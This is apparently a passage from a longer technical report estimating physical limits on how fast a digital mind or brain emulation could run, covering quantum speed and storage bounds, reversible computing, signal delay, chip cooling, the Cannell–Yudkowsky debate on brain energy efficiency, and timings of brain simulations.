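They also showed that ordinary large systems can in principle come very close to their limit. But *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies every system that exactly reaches the limit for a single change. The strict conditions for doing so exclude any system that has some chance of being in each of its possible states, including anything in thermal equilibrium with warm surroundings.

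A digital mind would be far from this limit. At 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 10,000 state changes per operation, it would need to hold only 3 × 10⁻¹¹ joules of usable energy. Running it a million times faster would raise that to 3 × 10⁻⁵ joules. A single switch with an energy of kT at room temperature could change state in 0.04 picoseconds, 25 billion times faster than a neuron's one-millisecond spike. These calculations don't show how to build such a switch or get a signal from one switch to the next in time.

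### How much information fits in a volume

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein used the thermodynamics of black holes to derive a limit on storage. A system of radius R and total energy E, including the energy equivalent of its mass, can hold at most

I = 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits,

where ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, this comes to 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. An emulation that needs 2 petabytes would use 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bits, smaller by a factor of 10²⁶.

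Only a black hole reaches the bound. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) calculates that a one-kilogram black hole would have a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres and hold 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits. By coincidence, that is nearly 5 petabytes, the top of the range given earlier for an emulation that learns. The black hole would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, and without a theory of quantum gravity, nobody knows whether the information could be retrieved even in principle.

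Counting atoms gives a more useful estimate of how small a memory could be. Lloyd sees no physical reason why a device could not store one bit per atom, and small quantum computers already store information on single atoms and nuclei. A kilogram of ordinary matter has about 10²⁵ nuclei, so a 2-petabyte memory with one bit per nucleus would weigh under two micrograms and fit in a speck about a tenth of a millimetre across. This estimate leaves out everything needed to read, write and protect the bits.

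### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, applied these limits to a hypothetical "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. He assumed that all its mass could serve as energy for computing. One kilogram is equivalent to 9 × 10¹⁶ joules (E = mc²), and the faster, two-state version of the Margolus–Levitin limit gives a maximum of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second for that energy. Dividing the energy among more gates doesn't change the total rate, because each gate slows in proportion.

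Lloyd calculated the maximum memory from the number of different states a litre with that much energy in it could take. This number is greatest when the energy is spread over all the available kinds of motion and radiation. Matter at rest has far fewer states, because most of its energy is locked up in its particles. To estimate the maximum, Lloyd treated all the energy as light in thermal equilibrium, at a temperature of 590 million kelvin, and got 2.1 × 10³¹ bits.

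Nothing solid survives at that temperature, and Lloyd compares the memory to a "thermonuclear explosion". The calculation also assumes complete control over every particle and no outside disturbance. Error correction alone would require the computer to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the power output of the Sun, even if fewer than one in 10¹⁰ operations went wrong. Lloyd says that we may never reach these limits, and he concludes that a real machine would have to run more slowly. His figures are upper bounds, and we can't infer from them how close an engineer could get.

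His estimate for ordinary matter is less extreme. With one bit per nucleus and 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second, a kilogram could perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second without using nuclear energy. But if each operation erased one bit, the heat at room temperature would be at least 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Even one erasure in every 10¹⁵ operations would produce 29 kilowatts, so such a machine would have to compute almost entirely without erasing anything.

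### Computing without erasing

Landauer knew that a computer could avoid erasure by saving everything it would normally discard, but he thought this only postponed erasure, because the memory would eventually fill up and need clearing. Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, found a way to clear the memory without erasure. The computer first runs the program while keeping a record of each step. It then copies the answer to blank memory, which loses no information. Finally, it runs the program backwards, using up the record as it goes, until only the original input and the copied answer remain.

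Bennett proved that any computation can be done reversibly. The reversible version takes about twice as many steps and needs enough extra memory to record every step of the original. The machine can save memory by working in segments and clearing the record after each one. For a program with n steps and s units of working memory, this reduces the temporary storage to about 2√(ns) units but doubles the running time again.

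A mind is harder to run reversibly than a calculation that ends, because it keeps running and the machine can't store all its past states. Suppose an emulation with 2 petabytes of memory performs 10¹⁹ operations per simulated second and records 32 bits for each. The record of one simulated second fills 40 exabytes, 20,000 times the emulation's own memory. Running the computation backwards clears the record but leaves two copies of the mind, one from the start of the second and one from the end. The machine has to erase the older copy, because a neuron model that resets after each spike doesn't preserve enough information to reconstruct the older copy from the newer one.

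At the Landauer limit, erasing that copy produces 46 microjoules of heat, compared with 0.9 joules for erasing 32 bits at every operation. The heat falls by a factor of 20,000, but the memory grows by about the same factor. Bennett's segments would reduce the extra memory to about 280 times the emulation's own, which would still make it hard to keep the machine small.

A computer that erases no information avoids Landauer's minimum, but friction or electrical resistance still produces heat when its parts or charges move. Friction increases with speed, so moving a part the same distance in twice the time produces half the heat. Adiabatic circuits reduce the heat from electrical resistance in the same way, by changing their voltages gradually. Existing adiabatic circuits give off considerably less heat than conventional ones.

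Bennett worked out the relation for a computer made of chemical reactions that can run either way. With no driving force, the computation wanders backwards and forwards at random. If each forward step releases a small energy ε, less than kT, the computation advances at a rate of

Gε/kT steps per second,

where G is the rate of the forward reactions. The enzyme that copies DNA into RNA works much like this. Bennett estimated that the cell's genetic machinery releases 5 to 50 kT per step, more than it would need to if it could run slowly.

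An ordinary program can't run on such a small push, because different histories can lead to the same state. A machine that drifts backwards from that state may follow a path it didn't arrive by. Bennett (1982) calculated that preventing this takes an extra kT ln 2 of energy at each point where histories merge, which is the same as Landauer's limit.

A reversible machine therefore produces more heat per step when it runs faster. Below kT per step, doubling the speed doubles both the heat of each step and the number of steps per second, so the power quadruples. A thousandfold speed-up takes a million times the power, compared with a thousand times for a machine with a fixed energy per operation. A designer can avoid some of this increase by using many slow devices in place of a few fast ones, but this makes the machine larger. Extra devices also help only with work that can be done at the same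 time, and in an emulation each moment of brain activity depends on the one before it.

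## Why a faster mind must be more compact, and how hot it gets

A faster mind needs a smaller machine so that its signals arrive on time, but a larger one to shed its heat. Above some speed, no machine size meets both requirements.

### How far a signal can travel in time

Suppose a signal takes a time T to cross the brain and the emulation runs at a speed-up factor of S. The signal must then cross the machine in T/S. If signals in the machine travel at speed v, the longest path can be at most

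L = vT/S.

On circuit boards, v is about half the speed of light, or 1.5 × 10⁸ metres per second. The middle column of the table assumes a crossing time of 10 milliseconds. The columns on either side use the brain's fastest and slowest fibres.

| Speed-up factor | Fastest fibres (1.25 ms) | Intermediate (10 ms) | Slowest fibres (300 ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 190 metres | 1.5 kilometres | 45 kilometres |
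| One million | 19 centimetres | 1.5 metres | 45 metres |
| One billion | 0.19 millimetres | 1.5 millimetres | 4.5 centimetres |

These limits apply to the length of a signal's path. In a cube whose wires run at right angles, the path between opposite corners is three times as long as a side, so a limit of 1.5 metres allows a cube only 50 centimetres on a side. Signals also travel several times more slowly through the thin wires inside chips than through those on boards. A machine that exceeds the limit can still run, but more slowly. If the path across a data hall is 100 metres, the speed-up can't exceed 15,000 times, even if networking and synchronisation add no delay.

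The limit loosens if distant parts of the brain can tolerate delay. Many of the brain's fibres are slow, so the machine has more time to deliver the signals they carry. At a speedup of one million, a signal that crosses the brain on the slowest fibres could travel 45 metres through the machine and still arrive on time. A designer could therefore keep neurons joined by fast fibres close together and place others farther apart. Delays longer than the brain's own would be riskier, because learning at synapses can depend on the order of spikes only tens of milliseconds apart. A mind of another design might consist of parts that rarely exchange results, and then each part would have to be compact but the whole would not.

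### Hanson's device-speed argument

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson argues that the cost of running an em is probably proportional to its speed up to at least a million times human speed, because a machine could have as many parts working at once as the brain does, and faster ones. He supports the figure with two comparisons in the chapter *Scales*.

One is between signal speeds, with electronic signals travelling one million to 300 million times faster than nerve signals. If signal delay limits the machine's speed, this ratio is the greatest speed-up for a machine the size of a brain, as in Drexler's estimate, and a machine half as wide could run twice as fast. This calculation uses the earlier delay limit to find the speed for a given width.

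Hanson also compares the speeds of neurons and electronic switches. A neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits he cites switch in 1.5 picoseconds, about 10 billion times faster. He supposes that a parallel program could compute a neuron's firing in 10,000 of these cycles, which would take 15 nanoseconds and make it about 1.3 million times faster than the neuron. Hanson adds that the argument holds only if energy and cooling are cheap enough to make such fast circuits worth using.

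The 10,000 cycles are a reasonable allowance. A neuron keeps receiving inputs during its 20 milliseconds, so a detailed model has to update it every 0.1 milliseconds, or 200 times. That allows 50 cycles per update. If each neuron has 2,000 synapses and enough adding circuits, the machine can sum all the inputs in pairs in 11 rounds, which leaves most of the 50 cycles for the neuron's own equations.

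The switching time is the weaker assumption. It describes a single device, but a processor's clock cycle must be long enough for signals to pass through a chain of switches and the wires between them. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, runs at 1,755 megahertz, so each cycle lasts 0.57 nanoseconds, 380 times as long as Hanson's. At that rate, 10,000 cycles take 5.7 microseconds, and the speed-up falls from 1.3 million to about 3,500.

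Waiting for faster clocks is unlikely to close this gap. Intel's desktop processors went from 100 megahertz in 1994 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a 38-fold rise. Over the next twenty years, the highest advertised speed rose to only 6.2 gigahertz. Until the mid-2000s, engineers could lower the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, so faster chips gave off little extra heat per square centimetre. Then leakage currents stopped them from lowering the voltage much further, so raising the clock rate made chips hotter. Manufacturers added more processors to each chip instead, which doesn't shorten the time needed for one update.

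Fetching data takes longer than calculating with it. Getting a number from main memory takes a processor roughly 100 nanoseconds. At 1,000 times biological speed, an emulation has only 100 nanoseconds to compute each update, which covers 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. Fetching many numbers at once doesn't help if each update depends on the result of the last. An emulation that runs much faster than 1,000 times biological speed must therefore store its synapses in memory beside the arithmetic circuits, where access takes about a nanosecond. This kind of memory takes up far more chip area per bit than main memory.

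A comment under the forum post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* considers the extreme case, in which every connection in a network has its own multiplying circuit. It estimates that such hardware could run one to two million times faster than a brain at the H100's clock rate, if the brain works at one or two kilohertz. By the comment's count, an H100 contains about 564,000 of these circuits, so an emulation with 170 trillion synapses would need the silicon of 300 million H100s, enough to cover a quarter of a square kilometre. Ground down to a tenth of a millimetre and stacked without gaps, the chips would make a cube nearly three metres wide, much larger than the 50 centimetres that the delay limit allows at a millionfold speedup. At 700 watts each, they would draw 210 gigawatts.

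### How much heat a fast mind gives off

Power rises at least in proportion to speed. The table shows the effect under three assumptions about the energy per operation. The Landauer limit is calculated for 1,000 erased bits per operation, between the 32 and 10,000 used earlier. The figure of 10⁻¹² joules is close to what present AI chips achieve on arithmetic.

| Energy per operation | 10 times | 1,000 times | One million times |
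|---|---|---|---|
| The brain's own | 200 watts | 20 kilowatts | 20 megawatts |
| Landauer limit, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in real time | 0.03 watts | 3 watts | 3 kilowatts |
| Landauer limit, 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in real time | 400 watts | 40 kilowatts | 40 megawatts |
| 10⁻¹² joules, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in real time | 10 kilowatts | 1 megawatt | 1 gigawatt |
| 10⁻¹² joules, 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in real time | 140 megawatts | 14 gigawatts | 14 terawatts |

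A mind running a million times faster than a human's, with the theoretical minimum energy use, could give off as little heat as an electric oven or as much as a small power station produces, depending on how much the brain computes. On present silicon, the detailed emulation would need about four times the world's average electricity output.

### What cooling can remove

Engineers measure cooling by heat flux, the watts removed from each square centimetre of surface. A fan and heat sink can remove roughly 100 W/cm². Zhou, Zhou and Yue (2026) judge in *A review of simulation, measurement techniques, and development in chip thermal design* that air cooling is close to its physical limit. Air cooling also limits compactness, because a high-performance heat sink is at least 10 centimetres wide, however small the chip beneath it.

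A cold plate, a metal block with liquid flowing through it, takes up less room. *The data center cooling state of play (2025)*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that current and announced plates remove about 100 to 300 W/cm², though the upper figure is a vendor's claim. *DeepStack* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin processor, cooled by a plate with fine channels, sustains at least 134 W/cm² in production.

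Much higher heat fluxes are possible when the liquid flows inside the chip. *High-Performance Heat Sinking for VLSI* (Tuckerman and Pease, 1981) explains why. A narrower channel removes heat better because the heat has less distance to travel from the wall into the stream. But because water is viscous, much less of it flows through a narrow channel at a given pressure. Tuckerman and Pease calculated that the best compromise for a chip one centimetre square was channels 57 micrometres wide, separated by walls of the same thickness. They etched similar channels into the back of a silicon wafer, and at 790 W/cm² the surface became at most 71 °C hotter than the incoming water. Others had suggested that physics would limit arrays of chips to about 20 W/cm², so estimated limits on cooling should be treated with some suspicion.

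Later designs shorten the channels by feeding them from many points along the chip. In 2020, Remco van Erp and colleagues in Switzerland built the channels and the electronics into the same piece of semiconductor. Their design removed more than 1,700 W/cm² of heat using 0.57 W/cm² of pumping power, according to EPFL POWERlab's *Microfluidic cooling of electronics*. Babar (2025) reports in *Next-Gen Cooling* that a group at Peking University added small jets and removed 3,000 W/cm² using 0.9 W/cm² of pumping power. In 2026, *Highly energy-efficient manifold microchannel for cooling electronics* described a cooler that removed over 2,000 W/cm² and kept the chip below 100 °C. The cooler and chip together were 0.88 millimetres thick.

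Water absorbs more heat per litre when it boils. In *Two-Phase Boiling in a Replaceable Embedded Heat Sink*, Huo and Sun (2025) removed 1,682 W/cm² with 70 milliwatts of pumping power, and 2,500 W/cm² at a higher flow rate. Their chip was made of silicon carbide, which tolerates up to 200 °C. They give 85 °C as the usual limit for silicon.

Most of these experiments used a heater about a centimetre across instead of a working processor. The closest to a product is a cooler from the chipmaker TSMC. Tom's Hardware reports that it removed 2 kilowatts from a full-sized chip, or about 320 W/cm², with water that entered at 40 °C. Zhou and colleagues name pressure drop, clogging and the difficulty of packaging as the main obstacles to wider use.

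### The smallest machine that can stay cool

A cube of side a has six faces. If coolant removes a flux q from every face, the smallest cube that can shed a power P has a side of

a = √(P/6q).

| Cooling | Flux (W/cm²) | 3 kilowatts | 20 megawatts | 40 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 100 | 2.2 cm | 1.8 m | 2.6 m |
| Cold plate in production | 134 | 1.9 cm | 1.6 m | 2.2 m |
| Best claimed cold plate | 300 | 1.3 cm | 1.1 m | 1.5 m |
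| Channels in silicon, 1981 | 790 | 0.8 cm | 65 cm | 92 cm |
| Channels in the chip, 2020 | 1,700 | 0.5 cm | 44 cm | 63 cm |
| Channels with jets, 2025 | 3,000 | 0.4 cm | 33 cm | 47 cm |

The sides shrink only with the square root of the cooling capacity. *DeepStack* also lists a through-chip design that can remove 14,100 W/cm², nearly five times the figure in the last row, but that would only halve the sides.

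On these figures, a million-fold mind of 20 or 40 megawatts could just fit in the 50-centimetre cube that the delay limit allows. But the formula assumes that the heat can get to the surface. A larger cube at the same power density has more heat to shed through each square centimetre of its faces, and the heat from the middle also has farther to go. In a solid cube that produces heat evenly throughout, the centre is hotter than the faces by

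ΔT ≈ 0.056 P/(ka),

where k is the material's thermal conductivity, about 1.5 watts per centimetre per degree for silicon. At 20 megawatts, the centre of the 33-centimetre cube would have to be more than 20,000 °C hotter than its faces. To keep the difference to 60 °C, a solid cube would have to be about 130 metres wide, far beyond the delay limit. The 3-kilowatt mind would still fit in two centimetres.

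Engineers face the same problem with stacks of only a few chips. According to a Purdue University (2017) researcher, the bottom chip in a stack of two has to run at much lower power because nothing cools it directly. *Opportunities and Challenges for 3D Systems and Their Design* (2025) notes more generally that temperature differences inside a stack grow with every added layer if the power density stays constant.

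The remedy is to send coolant between the layers. *Benchmarking study on the thermal management landscape for 3D ICs* compares this with other ways of cooling a three-layer, 672-watt stack, including cooling it from both sides. Both methods kept the temperature rise within 50 °C, but only cooling between the layers continues to work as the number of layers grows. *Heat removal performance scaling of interlayer cooled chip stacks* reports a test in which water removed 390 watts from a three-layer stack one centimetre square, or 3.9 kilowatts per cubic centimetre. At that rate, removing 20 megawatts would need a cube only 17 centimetres on a side. Drexler's mug-sized design would have to remove heat about ten times faster per unit of volume.

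But a 17-centimetre cube can't simply repeat the one-centimetre stack. The channels must fit between the vertical wires that connect the layers, and Brunschwiler (2009) found that this restricts the flow to a tenth of what a cold plate on the back of a chip would carry. With so little flow, the water warms enough to use up most of the temperature margin. Carrying off 20 megawatts with water that warms by 60 °C takes about 80 litres a second. Pushing that much through 50-micrometre channels 17 centimetres long would take more than 20 times atmospheric pressure, even if the channels filled half the cube.

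Short channels fed by wider pipes would need less pressure, but the pipes push the circuits apart and lengthen the signal paths. Hanson expects branching cooling pipes to fill about half the volume of an em city. If pipes doubled the volume of the 20-megawatt machine, its side would grow to about 22 centimetres. Nobody has built a computing block of that size with coolant running through it, so this figure extrapolates from a stack about a millimetre thick.

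### Which limit comes first

With internal cooling, the heat a cube can shed grows with its volume. Let P₁ be the power the mind needs in real time and ρ the heat that coolant can remove per unit of volume. The cube must have a volume of at least P₁S/ρ, and its side can be at most vT/3S. The two limits meet at

S⁴ = ρ(vT/3)³/P₁.

Assuming a 10-millisecond crossing time and cooling at half the measured 3.9 kilowatts per cubic centimetre, to leave room for pipes, a machine as efficient as the brain could run at most about 1.9 million times as fast as the brain. On present silicon, the limit is about 700,000 times for a mind that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 65,000 times for the detailed emulation, which would then draw 900 gigawatts in a cube less than eight metres wide. Heat per unit volume rises with the fourth power of speed, so hardware that used 10,000 times less energy would raise the limit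 only tenfold. These limits account only for heat and distance.

At 10 times human speed, power is the first limit. The mind that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would draw 10 kilowatts, which a single rack can handle, while the detailed emulation would draw 140 megawatts, as much as a large data centre. Delay and device speed are not a problem, since the signal path could be 150 kilometres long and the hardware would have 10 microseconds to compute each 0.1-millisecond update.

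At 1,000 times human speed, which limit comes first depends on how much the mind computes. The smaller mind would draw a megawatt, about as much as seven of the 140-kilowatt racks that hold Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, so the time needed to fetch data from memory would limit it before heat or distance did. Power would still be the first limit for the detailed emulation, which would need 14 gigawatts, or 100,000 such racks. At three square metres per rack, including the aisles, they would fill a square about 550 metres wide. A signal travelling parallel to the sides from one corner to the opposite one would cover about 1.1 kilometres, most of the 1.5-kilometre limit.

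At one million times the brain's speed, the first limit for present chips is device speed. Each update has to finish in 0.1 nanoseconds, but the H100's clock ticks once every 0.57 nanoseconds. If switches were much faster and used no more energy than the brain does, heat and signal delay would become the limits at the same time. Cooling would require a cube about 22 centimetres wide, with a signal path of up to 65 centimetres. That path is short enough to match a 10-millisecond crossing of the brain, but more than three times too long to match the brain's fastest fibres, so the neurons those fibres connect would have to sit close together.

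## Does the brain already compute near the energy limit?

A mind running a million times faster than a person's would give off 20 megawatts of heat if its hardware used as much energy per operation as the brain does. Estimates of how far better hardware could lower that figure range from about tenfold to half a million-fold. The low estimate comes from *Brain Efficiency* (2022), a LessWrong post by Jacob Cannell, who has a background in machine learning and GPU programming. He argued that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best that a conventional computer of its size could do. The high estimate comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2021 that the brain's computation is half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. If Cannell is right, only a different kind of computing could make a fast mind give off much less heat than a sped-up brain.

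### Cannell's argument

Cannell starts with the reliability of a switch. A switch holds its bit behind an energy barrier, and random thermal motion can carry the bit over it. With a barrier of energy E, the chance of an error is about e^(−E/kT). At room temperature, a barrier of 0.1 electronvolts fails once or twice in a hundred tries, while a barrier of one electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules) fails about once in 10¹⁷. Conventional circuits turn all that energy into heat when they switch, so a reliable bit dissipates about 55 times the Landauer limit.

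Cannell then applies the same energy per bit to wires. He models a wire as a row of tiles one nanometre long, roughly the quantum wavelength of an electron with one electronvolt of energy. Each time a bit passes from one tile to the next, one bit's worth of energy is lost. At one volt, a signal uses about 100 femtojoules per bit for each millimetre (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). At a tenth of a volt, with error correction for noise, it uses about 10. Real wires on chips lose about this much, which Cannell takes as strong support for the model.

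His figures for the brain imply about 10⁹ metres, or 10¹⁸ nanometres, of nerve fibres and dendrites, each carrying 10 bits per second. The wiring therefore needs at least

10 bits/s × 10¹⁸ nm × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nm = 1 watt.

Synapses need a similar amount of power. Cannell treats each arriving spike as a multiplication by the synapse's strength, carried out by a flow of ions. Random variation in the number of ions limits the precision, so each extra bit takes about four times as many ions. Eight bits take about 100,000 ions, close to estimates of how many cross the receiving cell's membrane when a synapse is active. At 0.1 electronvolts per ion and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second, the synapses need roughly 0.1 to 1 watt. Cannell puts the brain's actual power use at 10 watts.

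The same reasoning gives a minimum size. Cannell estimates that if the brain needed no room for cooling and maintenance, its radius could shrink by a factor of 100 at most, and more likely by a factor of 10. Shorter wires would save energy, so he allows that a smaller machine could be a few orders of magnitude more energy-efficient than the brain.

His wire model also explains why GPUs simulate brains so inefficiently. Reading 10¹⁵ bits of synaptic strengths from memory three centimetres away takes 3 kilojoules, so doing this 100 times per second takes 300 kilowatts. A brain stores each strength where it is used and sends only the neurons' outputs over long distances, which Cannell estimates is 10,000 times more efficient. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers on a chip can take 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory takes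 about 64,000 times as much. Much of the efficiency gap between present chips and the brain therefore comes from the distance between memory and arithmetic, and engineers could narrow that gap without new physics.

### What a spike costs

Yudkowsky's case is based on how neurons send spikes. He points out, in a passage quoted in Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), that each stretch of a nerve fibre must pump thousands of ions back across its membrane before it can fire again.

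Neuroscientists have estimated how much energy this pumping uses. In 2001, David Attwell and Simon Laughlin drew up an influential energy budget for rat cortex, with neurons firing four times a second. According to *Synapses*, a review of the brain's energy use, they attributed 47% of the energy to spikes, 34% to currents in the receiving neurons, 13% to keeping cells at their resting voltage, and 6% to recycling transmitter and moving calcium.

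Their figure for spikes was too high because they extrapolated from the squid's giant axon, which wastes more sodium on each spike than a mammal's fibres do. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports that the sodium entering during a spike is only 25% above the theoretical minimum. That minimum is for a spike made of ion currents, so other ways of signalling might need less. A revised budget in *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* attributes about 20% of the energy to spikes and 50% to their effects on receiving neurons.

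In the revised budget, a spike uses 1.2 × 10⁸ molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel. Older estimates, which *The effect of inhibition on rate code efficiency indicators* still uses, are about three times higher. The pump moves three sodium ions per ATP, so it moves about 360 million for each spike. One ATP provides about 20 kT of energy, according to *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information*. A spike therefore takes about 10 picojoules, enough to erase 3.4 billion bits at the Landauer limit. If a neuron sends 10 bits per second in four spikes, each spike carries 2.5 bits and uses over a billion times the minimum energy, a far larger gap than Yudkowsky's.

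The same spike is nearly optimal by Cannell's rule. A billion metres of wiring divided among 86 billion neurons comes to 1.2 centimetres each. Sending 2.5 bits that far at 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre takes 3 picojoules, so the real spike uses only three or four times the minimum. The comparison is rough because the ATP count comes from rodents. The two sides disagree about whether sending a bit farther has to take more energy, not about how much energy a spike uses.

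Nerves may have two limits that a metal wire would not have to share. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel suggests that nerves use so much energy partly because a large system with many moving parts needs redundancy. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that human nerve fibres may already be about as small as physics permits.

### Does a wire have to lose energy?

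Thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a LessWrong post by DaemonicSigil, gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy.

Steven Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, explains in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) why wires on chips lose energy anyway. A wire and the metal around it form a capacitor, which the chip must charge or discharge whenever the wire's voltage changes. If half the bits differ from the one before, the average loss per bit is

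½CV² per unit of length,

where C is the capacitance per unit of length and V is the voltage. With Byrnes's assumptions, C is about 90 picofarads per metre, which gives 11 femtojoules per millimetre at 500 millivolts. This is also close to what real chips lose, so the agreement that impressed Cannell doesn't favour his model over the standard one.

In the standard model, the loss depends on a voltage that engineers choose to suit their transistors. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a receiver could distinguish a signal of 0.7 millivolts from the noise in a wire. Since the loss grows with the square of the voltage, the higher voltage loses about 500,000 times as much energy. To use the lower voltage, engineers would need a tiny voltage converter at every transistor or a different kind of switch, such as a mechanical relay whose moving arm carries the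 charge of many electrons. Byrnes says laboratories have demonstrated some of these approaches, but he doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon.

He also rejects treating the wire as a row of tiles. If a circuit raises the voltage at one end of a 100-micrometre wire over a tenth of a nanosecond, the whole wire rises together. No tile holds an old bit that the next one has to overwrite, so the Landauer limit doesn't apply along the wire.

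*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reproduces a direct counterexample that uses a longer cable, from a winning entry in a contest to check Cannell's claims. If one watt of signal at 5 gigahertz enters 100 metres of a certain coaxial cable, 906 milliwatts turn into heat. The cable could in theory still carry 160 billion bits per second, or about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. This figure leaves out the electronics at each end, and Cannell replied that real coaxial links use 1 to 5 femtojoules. Another critic mentioned 10-gigabit Ethernet, whose electronics draw 2 to 5 watts at each end of a 100-metre copper cable.

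| Link | Femtojoules per bit per millimetre |
|---|---|
| Tile model, 1 volt | 100 |
| Tile model, 0.1 volts | 10 |
| Capacitor formula, 1 volt | 44 |
| Capacitor formula, 0.1 volts | 0.4 |
| Capacitor formula, 0.7 millivolts | 0.00002 |
| 10-gigabit Ethernet, with its electronics | 2 to 5 |
| Coaxial cable, heat in the cable only | 0.05 |

The cables show that Cannell's figure is not a fundamental limit. He later regretted calling it fundamental and said he had meant a trade-off between space and energy in dense, conventional wiring. The cables don't refute that narrower claim, because coaxial cable is too bulky to wire a brain-sized machine.

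Cannell had excluded optical and superconducting links from the start. Light has a wavelength about a thousand times longer than an electron's, so he considers optical parts too bulky for short connections. One optical link he cites uses 5 picojoules per bit, so it uses less energy than a wire at 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre only over distances longer than five centimetres. DaemonicSigil accepts the case against optics but sees no reason to dismiss superconductors, since some already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. An ideal refrigerator at that temperature uses about three joules to remove each joule of heat, which adds little to the total energy use if the wires lose almost nothing.

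In April 2023, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel posted *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* because he couldn't assess the claims himself. The post drew over 100 comments, and in July he awarded $150 each to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, Ege Erdil and spxtr. He had once given a talk on Cannell's view but now thought the tile model was probably invalid, though he still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. He described himself as a layman and awarded the prizes for new technical arguments, so the contest's result is weaker evidence than the calculations.

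### Reliable switches and unreliable synapses

DaemonicSigil also disputes how much energy a reliable bit uses. A circuit needs a high energy barrier to protect the bit, but it can recover most of the barrier's energy. The experiments that erased bits within 1% of the Landauer limit support this, although they ran far too slowly for a computer. Cannell replied that conventional circuits don't recover this energy, and he agreed that he should have written "limits for conventional computation".

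DaemonicSigil calculates that multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally could take as little as 0.32 electronvolts, compared with thousands for Cannell's flow of ions. But that is the energy needed to erase 16 bits, and a real multiplier contains thousands of transistors that erase additional bits.

A synapse may not need eight bits of precision. Cannell cites measurements from the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, that put the average at about five. By his fourfold rule, a five-bit synapse needs 1/64 as many ions as an eight-bit one, though he expects the most precise synapses to dominate the total. Synapses are also unreliable and often release no transmitter when a spike arrives. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* found that unreliable release made a simulated network that learned to recognise objects more energy-efficient.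 So unreliability isn't necessarily wasteful, but it does make an exact multiplier a doubtful standard for how much energy a synapse needs.

The size of the gap also depends on how much useful computation the brain does. Yudkowsky's factor of half a million is correct if thinking requires erasing about 10¹⁶ bits per second. If it requires 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on ordinary logic that erases 10,000 bits per operation, the factor falls to about 700. A program that did the same thinking in fewer operations would raise it again. Cannell thinks the brain's methods are efficient too. People recognise what they see in perhaps a dozen to a hundred steps of neural processing, and artificial networks trained on images develop first layers much like those of the visual cortex. He concedes that this evidence is weaker than the physics, and it comes mostly from vision, so it is a poor guide to how efficiently people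 reason.

### What the answer would change

If Cannell is right about energy, a fast mind would give off a lot of heat, but it would still be possible. He notes that even circuits running at the brain's 70 millivolts could switch a thousand times faster than neurons. In his view, the brain is slow because an animal has little energy, and a large, slow memory uses it better than a small, fast one. A data centre can buy more power. He also claims that a superintelligence could not think much faster than an artificial brain, but he is comparing machines with the same hardware and clock rate, so the claim doesn't limit how much faster than a person either could think.

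If Yudkowsky's figure is right and engineers could reach the energy limit, a human-equivalent mind would need 40 microwatts in real time and 40 watts at a million times that speed. It could be portable, whereas a mind that fit Cannell's figure would need its own power supply and cooling plant. Using half a million times less energy would raise the top speed allowed by heat and distance only about 27-fold, from 1.9 million to roughly 50 million times the brain's speed, because heat per unit volume rises with the fourth power of speed.

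Engineers could test the claim about wires by building a dense chip that signals at 0.1 volts and measuring its total energy use, including voltage conversion and error correction. Cannell's model predicts about 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, while the capacitor formula predicts 0.4 femtojoules plus whatever the extra circuits use. The claim about the brain is harder to test because nobody knows how much of what neurons do is necessary for thinking. The most direct test would be to replace a well-understood piece of neural tissue, such as part of a retina, with a circuit that gives the same responses at the same speed, and compare their power use.

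## Brain simulations timed against living brains

The fastest digital simulation of cortex at its natural density of connections covers one square millimetre and runs 22.7 times faster than real time. The largest brain simulation has as many neurons as a human brain and runs 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Both simulate each neuron as a single unit, called a point neuron, and neither can learn.

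| Year | Network | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Randomly connected network | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 82,944 processors | 1/2,400 |
| 2018 | 1 mm² of cortex | 77,169 | 300 million | 12 server nodes | 1/2.5 |
| 2019 | Same | Same | Same | 12 boards of neuromorphic chips | 1 |
| 2021 | Same | Same | Same | 1 GPU | 1.4 |
| 2021 | Same | Same | Same | 2 server nodes | 1.9 |
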